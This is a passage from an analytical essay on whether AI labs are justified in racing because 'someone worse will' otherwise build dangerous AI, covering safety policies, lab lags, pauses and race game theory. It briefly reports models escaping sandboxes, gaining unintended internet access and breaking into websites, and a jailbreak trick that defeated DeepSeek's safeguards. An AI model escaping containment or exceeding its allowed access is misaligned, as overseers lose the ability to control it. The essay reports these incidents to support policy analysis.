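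In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that had paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

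Anthropic stated that rivals might carry on with weaker protections if it paused, and that its absence could make the world less safe. It didn't say what probability it meant by "likely enough", how long a pause it had in mind, how far behind the rivals were or how much less safe the world would be. "Could" is also weak support for replacing a commitment, because a lone pause could make the world less safe even if it would probably make it safer.

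Anthropic (2026) gave somewhat different reasons in a post about the rewrite. It said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Its example was a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND had called the standard "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would likely require help from national security agencies.

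That third reason makes the counterfactual more important. If a company can't build the safeguards its own policy requires, it has to stop under that policy, whatever its rivals are doing. To go ahead without them, it needs a further argument, and Anthropic argued that someone worse would go ahead if it didn't. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly and before it reached the strictest levels. It mentioned and rejected the option of keeping the promise but defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always pass.

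Part of the old promise remains in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models are being careful, it also promises to match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. Both promises make sense because they apply when the claim that "someone worse will" go ahead is false.

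However, the burden of proof has moved. In 2023 Anthropic needed evidence of a reckless rival before it could relax its rules, whereas now it has to wait only if it has evidence that its rivals are slow or careful. Anthropic acknowledges that this evidence will often be unclear, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. When it is unclear, neither promise applies. Anthropic also says, more explicitly since April 2026, that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. On 2 December its policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

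These definitions began to matter in November 2026, when it became a practical question whether a competitor would soon have a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic takes to include an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because only the earlier one was limited to a single released model.

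On 30 November Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, for its next system until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier the company had warned against pausing alone.

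The delay is consistent with the warning, because a pause of a few weeks uses up little of a lead. The response so far is mildly encouraging. Lotz reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but after only a few days it is too soon to know what its engineers will do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". He says the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. This explains what makes one developer worse than another, which Altman did not do in 2015. Amodei does not estimate how much danger each of these practices removes.

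### What the other companies wrote

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause for the case where another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
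- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, so OpenAI would have to point to a system that exists. It wouldn't have to predict what rivals would do during a pause, which is the most difficult forecast and the one Anthropic's policy relies on. OpenAI would still have to estimate how much its own change would add to the risk, and it doesn't define "meaningfully".

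Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It didn't specify an event that would lead it to forgo them, promise to announce such a decision, or argue that a rival would do more harm. It argued that careful work by one company achieves little if others don't match it. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a terrorist refused by one model can try another, but less so for loss of control, where each company's system adds its own chance of an accident.

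Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, and Meta would stop development if it could not reduce that risk. If another company released an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model might no longer meet this definition, even though its capabilities had not changed. The framework doesn't need to mention a worse competitor, because a competitor's release already changes the result of the test.

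None of the three clauses includes an estimate of how likely a rival is to act or how much harm would result if it did. This is partly excusable because the clauses are rules for future cases, but the companies also didn't specify how much added risk would be too much.

A different company can also quickly come to be seen as the reckless one. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted a warning that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic did not. For a few weeks, someone at OpenAI could have made the same argument Anthropic made in February, with Anthropic as the reckless rival.

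### Anthropic's benefits argument

If other developers will build dangerous AI anyway, Anthropic needs to show that its own presence does some good. It tried to do so in a section on the benefits of staying at the frontier in its *Risk Report* (2026), published with the new policy in February. Anthropic says it counts only "differential impacts, beyond those of the industry as a whole", which are the right impacts to count. The table lists the report's benefits and examples, along with what a reader would need to know to tell whether each benefit would have happened without Anthropic.

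| Benefit | Anthropic's examples | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Directing AI towards good uses | Discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofits; scientific tools that over 10,000 scientists used in 28 days | How many would have done as well with another company's model |
| Making safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt | Training and testing methods that others use; filters against misuse | How much later others would have developed or adopted them |
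| Informing the public and governments | Reports on its models' dangers; support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | What governments would have learned or done without Anthropic |

The report doesn't answer the questions in the last column. They matter because the argument that "someone else would have done it" applies to benefits as well as harms. If Anthropic discounts the danger of its models because a competitor would have released similar ones, it must also discount the help they give nonprofits and scientists, who could have used the competitor's models.

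The second benefit has the best evidence. Anthropic has pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Some of that might have happened anyway, because the British government was asking AI companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. And if competitors do follow Anthropic's example, they may also drop commitments when Anthropic does.

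Anthropic also acknowledged that it might be speeding up its rivals, and described several ways this could happen. Other developers can train their models on Claude's answers (a practice known as distillation), which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They can learn its methods from leaks or by studying its models. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

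This is the acceleration effect, and few companies describe their own contribution to it so clearly. Anthropic then wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster progress raises or lowers overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also bring advanced AI before computing power is plentiful enough to speed up progress even more.

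Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It put no number on either the costs or the benefits, and called the effects of acceleration "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze". It also relied on its finding that the risks from its models were low. If the risks were low, modest benefits would outweigh them. Anthropic expected to depend more on the benefits section as the risks rose. Under its policy, it must publish a comparison with competitors only if the industry-wide risk is high and it is relying on marginal risk. So in February it did not have to publish how much worse its competitors were, which is a central part of the counterfactual.

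By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low, up from "very low" in February, and was less confident in the rating. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the company's new list of benefits. The list includes the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also includes the company's support for state safety laws, its research on models' character and welfare, and its openness about its own mistakes. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test.

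Mowshowitz thinks several of these claims have merit but sums up the argument as "You should see the other guy." He adds that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether Anthropic should exist, which is fair but applies equally to any company judging itself. He also says Anthropic's list of forms of acceleration omits the fact that people push harder when they are behind, which he thinks has had a large effect on OpenAI.

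Anthropic did estimate something just as uncertain in the same report. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave each group that might develop a new biological or chemical weapon far worse than COVID-19 a 1 to 10 per cent chance of trying, and each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. It put the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. The overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

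Mowshowitz thinks even the top of that range is too low, and the range is imprecise, since its top is 400 times its bottom. But because the estimate is broken into steps, he can see which one he disagrees with. Anthropic could break down the harm of holding back in the same way, starting with the chance that a particular competitor would release a comparable model within a year.

### Governments

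Other American officials have made the claim about China, usually with even less detail than Bessent. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He treated China's response as uncertain, which is more accurate than Bessent's "the Chinese won't pause", but he gave no probability for his extreme worst case.

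The claim has also supported formal decisions. In December 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order stating that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order rests on the assumption that those laws would slow American companies enough to affect the race, but it contains no estimate of the delay. A law that requires a company to publish a safety framework delays it far less than a ban on training would, so the argument about China is a weaker reason to oppose such a law.

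Some official Chinese statements suggest concern about the same dangers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

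The warnings in the party's own journal make a joint slowdown somewhat more likely, and anyone who claims that China would carry on whatever America did should have to explain why the journal is printing them. But they don't show that China would stop alone. Publishing an essay doesn't commit China to slowing down, and a government can publicise a danger in the hope that its competitors will slow down first. Two months before the essay appeared, the Foreign Ministry had dismissed American companies' warnings as fear-mongering.

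Britain shares the fear of a race but has drawn the opposite conclusion. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham accepts that one country's restraint isn't enough, and so wants to negotiate. He gave no estimate of how likely an agreement is, though his argument depends on one as much as Bessent's depends on an estimate of what China would do. Britain would also lose less than America by holding back, because its companies aren't in the lead.

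Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham thought international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

Anthropic has similarly written that slowing AI development to give people more time would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). "Effectively" presumably means that others would slow down too. Amodei accordingly proposed principles for legislation in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes one of them as a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law binding every American developer would remove the argument about domestic competitors, leaving only the argument about foreign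 ones.

### Staying or leaving

Individual employees face the same argument when they decide whether to stay at an AI company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

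The usual argument against resigning is that the company would fill the post with someone who cares less. This argument is stronger for researchers than for companies, because a researcher who resigns usually leaves a vacancy that the company will try to fill, while a laboratory that closes doesn't leave a vacancy that only one rival can fill. The effect of resigning then depends on how the replacement differs from the person who left. If the replacement is less careful, the safeguards get worse, and if they are also less skilled, the company's dangerous models arrive later. Someone deciding whether to stay has to estimate both effects, but the usual argument covers only the first.

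A researcher who does safety work therefore has a stronger case for staying than one who makes models more capable. The case also depends on whether the researcher can influence decisions, because a careful employee whom managers always overrule protects nobody by being careful and may make the company look safer than it is.

People who resign can also have effects beyond leaving a job to be filled. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos quietly, and the work went on without him. Coxon's resignation was public, and attention to the dangers of AI surged afterwards. That attention may have made regulation more likely, though nobody can yet show that it did, and most resignations attract far less notice.

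That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his own estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. That is an absolute risk, and whether he should stay at Anthropic depends on how much his leaving would change it. One person's leaving would probably change it very little in either direction, and people with a salary and colleagues they like have a motive to believe that staying helps.

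Bengio was addressing everyone who puts safety first. A company can replace one worried researcher within months, but it would have much more trouble replacing all of them at once, because few people have the skills and many of those who do share the worry. So each researcher can be right that leaving alone would achieve little, even if leaving together would slow the company down. Whether the slowdown would make the world safer would depend on what the other companies did next.

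## Would another AI developer really do the same, and do it worse?

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The New York Times later reported that some OpenAI executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

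Another developer, OpenAI, did release a chatbot within about half a year of Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have acted because Anthropic waited. If anything, it hurried because it expected rivals not to wait. No one has shown that ChatGPT did more harm than an early Claude would have. "Someone worse will" combines several claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

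### How many months behind?

Evaluators usually express the gap between developers as a lag, the number of months between the leader's first model to reach a given score and the follower's best model, which has the same score. The research group Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each use their own set of tests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK AISI results. Some of the comparisons concern open-weight models, which anyone can copy and alter because their developers publish the files needed to run them. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

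| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Clark, quoting UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

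These lags are less exact than they look. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Epoch AI scored V3.2 at 144.6 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index had been rising by 14 points a year, so the 7.4-point gap is equivalent to about six months. But each score has a margin of error, and within those margins the gap could be anywhere from about six weeks to about fourteen months. Both extremes are unlikely, but the index is not precise enough to support a policy that depends on whether the lead is four months or eight.

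American companies are closer to one another. Within a month at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 154.0, 149.9 and 152.0, with overlapping margins of error. When one of these companies says another could soon take the same step, it is almost certainly right.

Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind the best models, but also gives the gap as 8 points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right if the best models have been improving faster than that in 2026. Faster progress covers the same gap in fewer months, so a developer can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability.

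The choice of tests can matter more than the margin of error. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI, which had committed to a list of tests before seeing any results, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 96. On a private test that CAISI had built, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train towards public tests, even without meaning to, so the private test is better evidence.

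DeepSeek had an obvious interest in the lag appearing short. CAISI's interest is less clear, because the American government wants customers to think Chinese models are inferior but also cites how close China is as its reason not to pause. Estimates from within that government differed. Scott Bessent put the American lead at three to six months in April, and CAISI published an estimate of eight months on 1 May.

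### The lead that vanished in July

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, of the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

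A week later, the two governments' evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, published hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to write attacks using 41 known flaws in the code that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

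But K3 did complete that whole attack once in ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. A Chinese developer therefore took about three months to match a dangerous ability, and had still not matched the reliability of the two best American models, which succeeded six and seven times in ten. Anyone who says a rival will "do the same" within some number of months should specify whether they mean the ability or the reliability, though one success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

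Newspapers often report the gap between leading models as a percentage, which is close to meaningless. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". Fortune (2026) gives the figures behind this, an American lead of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, on Arena in March. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent, even though the models hadn't changed.

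Other percentages on different scales have fallen too. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure went from 9 per cent in May to 6 in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. These figures suggest that Chinese models were catching up on ordinary tasks, but they don't measure how long a pause would have to last to use up the lead. Not everyone has agreed on the direction, either. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might drop up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

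All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but the leading developers also have models they haven't released. A contributor to the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* pointed out that Anthropic was already using Mythos internally in February 2026, and thought this alone increased the apparent lag from under two months to about six. By August Anthropic had another model, known only as Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than its best released model and meant only for internal use. Chinese companies may also hold models back, though they seem to release the ones they publish soon after training. The true lead is therefore probably longer than released models suggest, which helps anyone who wants to pause and weakens the claim that a pause would be ruinous.

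### What makes a developer worse?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so even Anthropic could have improved a great deal by adopting practices from other companies' policies.

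The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their conduct as well as their written policies in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, got a D, and a third Chinese company, Alibaba, got a D minus. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as humans.

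By these grades, the three leading American companies are more careful than the Chinese ones, but Meta and xAI score so close to DeepSeek that a developer's country is a poor guide to how careful it is. The grades of the top three differ too little to support strong conclusions. If Anthropic pauses and OpenAI takes the step instead, the index gives no reason to expect more harm, though it gives some reason if xAI takes the step.

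A counterfactual harm estimate depends on how likely one company is to cause a catastrophe relative to another, and neither comparison measures this. Nobody knows whether a C+ company is half as likely as a D company to cause one, or nine-tenths as likely. Both comparisons also favor companies that disclose more. The institute itself has noted that publishing safety policies is less customary in China, where companies rely more on government rules. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published a framework, so none of their twelve was Chinese. Scores also go out of date. Two months after ranking first, Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause.

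A company's conduct can differ from what it writes. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company with the highest score, disclosed a series of its own failures, which Mowshowitz lists. In one set of tests its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. For almost a year, about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people working for an outside contractor also ran without the filters against biological weapons.

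A laboratory that never looks for accidents will report none, so it would be a mistake to count such disclosures against Anthropic while treating silence elsewhere as a clean record. But the disclosures show that a company's belief that it is more careful than others needs checking, and outsiders cannot do that checking for the Chinese companies at all.

The clearest evidence that Chinese developers are worse concerns misuse. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's K3 did not stop it from attempting to build attacks. Their tests did not compare refusals, because they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. CAISI did compare refusals in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for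 the American models. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights within days of the tests, and once weights are public, users can remove the model's safeguards. American companies, including OpenAI, also publish weights, though usually not those of their strongest models.

Chinese law is stricter than American federal law in one respect. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. Under an accompanying standard, developers should check that their model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Most of these requirements concern political and other unlawful content, so a model that meets them may still help a hacker. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover a model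 that causes harm inside the laboratory.

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons, but only as guidance. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. It is hard to say how much difference either has made. The evidence doesn't show that Chinese laboratories pose a greater risk of loss of control than American ones. The known escapes happened at American companies, which have the most capable models and report the most.

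### Do the leaders speed up their rivals?

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and announced that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". ChatGPT had earlier led Google's managers to declare a "code red". In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 led Altman to declare one at OpenAI, which released GPT-5.2 within two weeks.

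In each case a company hurried because another had moved. These cases are weaker evidence about the pace of research, since a company can bring forward only what it has largely built already. An earlier release may still mean less time for testing. We also can't observe how fast OpenAI would have moved with no competitor behind it. And these cases became known because the reaction was dramatic.

The best-documented way of speeding up a rival is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was doing this, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. In its February risk report, Anthropic conceded that it might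 be helping others build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", and called this a caveat to its finding that its risks were low.

People in the industry disagree about how much distillation helps. In a policy paper looking ahead to 2028, Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the view that Chinese open models advance simply by copying.

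This dispute affects the argument that "someone worse will" do it anyway. If Anthropic is right, part of China's speed comes from American releases, so an American pause would slow China too. If Angelopoulos is right, China would continue more or less regardless, but American companies have less reason to blame their shrinking lead on theft. The truth may lie in between, and a developer can consistently hold that rivals copy some things and invent others. But it can't consistently tell Congress that its rivals depend on copying while telling its critics that those rivals would get there just as soon with nothing to copy.

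A company can also keep using a model internally without selling access to it, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so that rivals can't collect its answers. Mowshowitz suggests that fear of accelerating other developers may have been one of Anthropic's reasons. Internal use protects a company's lead better than release does, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an accident inside the company.

Anthropic is unsure whether speeding up all AI developers is good or bad overall. One worry is that faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but still too weak to be very dangerous. But faster progress may also mean that very advanced AI arrives while developers still use roughly today's methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce AI with dangerous goals.

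Two of Anthropic's reasons for welcoming speed fit badly with its own account of how it speeds up other developers. Faster progress preserves democracies' lead only if their rivals don't share in it, but rivals can share in it through distillation and leaked ideas. Anthropic also hopes that advanced AI will arrive before computing power is plentiful, but says that its orders encourage suppliers to build more. Its argument about today's methods is stronger, though it depends on a guess about future methods. The reasons for fearing speed don't depend on such a guess, because faster progress directly reduces the time for testing and regulation.

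### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026 outsiders had a rare chance to see what rivals do when a leading developer stops. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and planned for it to last two weeks. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

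Four days before the first pause, Axios reported that Anthropic would not release Model 2 but was not broadly slowing its development. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the whole frontier seemed "sort of paused", like a motor race under a caution flag, though no company had formally agreed to anything.

Between the two pauses, AI developers began to talk more cooperatively. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had told his staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The next day, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If the claim were right, we would expect a rival to rush to exploit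 OpenAI's absence, but none of these reports describes that happening.

Still, the pauses show very little. A company that releases a major model every two months will release none in three-quarters of two-week periods, whatever its rivals are doing. Training a large model takes months, so a rival that decided on 18 August to speed up might not have finished one before OpenAI was back at work. It also had little reason to change its plans for such a short pause. Even on the shortest estimate of the American lead over China, three months, a two-week pause uses up about a sixth of it.

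Both pauses also followed frightening accidents, which gave every laboratory its own reason to slow down, and by August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release. OpenAI was also short of computing power, according to Siddiqui, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage may have made pausing easier, though it doesn't show that the pause was insincere.

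Endorsing a slower pace also requires little of a company, and it can be profitable. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others were catching up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that a company putting safety before speed in its own decisions is different from a whole field finding ways to stop a race to the bottom. OpenAI's pauses were a company's own decisions. A six-month pause, with rivals disclosing when they started training and how much computing power they used, would be a much better test. Anthropic's delay of its next training run, which Lotz reported, will last at least a month and has no fixed end, so how much it can show depends on how long it lasts.

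### A race, or just people racing?

If one developer stops, whether its rival also stops depends on what each stands to gain. In an example with invented numbers, two developers can each build a powerful AI or hold back. If one wins without a disaster, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If there is a disaster, each loses 100, whoever caused it. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one developer's average result under three assumptions about the danger.

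| What happens | 5% chance of disaster, whether one or both build | 10% if one builds, 15% if both do | 10% if one builds, 30% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, the rival holds back | +4.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Both build | −5 | −15 | −30 |
| You hold back, the rival builds | −14.5 | −19 | −19 |

The −1 could come, for example, from a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

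With a 5 per cent danger, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to build whatever its rival does. Both build and end up at −5, although both would have preferred 0. With the middle set of numbers, they face the trust dilemma described in *The Manhattan Trap*. A developer still does better to build if its rival builds, but it would rather hold back if its rival holds back. An agreement to hold back can then last without punishments, because neither developer gains by breaking it.

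More generally, suppose *d* is the chance of disaster when one side builds alone, *D* the cost of disaster and *W* the value of winning. A developer prefers that nobody builds when

*d* × *D* > (1 − *d*) × *W*

If *d* is 10 per cent, disaster must be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and if *d* is 1 per cent, more than 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include the harm from losing to the rival, so Bessent's fear of China getting ahead is a reason not to stop alone, but it isn't a reason to reject a joint stop.

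Even in a trust dilemma, two governments that would both rather stop may both carry on. With the middle numbers, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too, and it is hard to be that sure about a secret project in another country without inspections.

Katja Grace goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that people can race without being in an arms race, because going fast may be a bad move even for a selfish player. She imagines rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. Seeing other cities do this is no reason for a city to want the biggest horse in its own square. This case is the last column of the table, where holding back is better whatever the rival does.

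The best reply to Grace is that a rival acts on its own beliefs, which may be mistaken. A government that thinks the danger is 1 per cent will behave as if it were in the first column, and persuading the US government that the race is foolish won't stop China. If the rival's AI turns out to be beneficial, the country that refused to build will regret it. When the rival is going to build anyway, the first two columns both favour building.

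That reply doesn't refute Grace's argument, though it does work against anyone who thinks pointing out the bad incentives is enough to end the race. In the last column, building is the wrong choice even if the rival can't be persuaded to stop. With these numbers, joining the race is worse than staying out once it raises the total chance of disaster above 19 per cent. So the dispute depends on how much danger a second racer adds, by making its own mistakes and by hurrying the first. It could add a lot if the main danger is loss of control. If the main danger is that one side attacks the other with its AI, a second racer may add much less, and might even help with defence.

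The reply also assumes that the rival's decision is already fixed. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) reports that officials in both Washington and Beijing have voiced concern about AI's dangers. The heads of the largest American AI labs also say they would slow down together. If they mean it, they don't believe their rivals' decisions are fixed.

### How each part of the claim holds up

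When one leading American company develops a new ability, another will almost certainly match it within a few months. Chinese developers will probably match it too, about four to nine months later on most tests and later still on the hardest hacking tasks. These forecasts only cover ability, and a rival that could release a dangerous model may not choose to.

There is good evidence that a rival would do worse at preventing misuse if it is a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and fairly good evidence if it is xAI or Meta. The differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too small and too poorly measured to justify a risky deployment. Nobody has evidence for reliably ranking developers on loss of control.

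The claim depends on replacement, meaning that a rival acts only because someone else held back, and there is almost no evidence for this. The little evidence that exists suggests instead that deployment prompts or helps rivals to act. Companies bring releases forward when a rival moves, and Chinese developers collect answers from each new American model. This effect is probably real, though its size is unknown, and anyone who leaves it out when defending a deployment is counting only the rival behaviour that supports their case.

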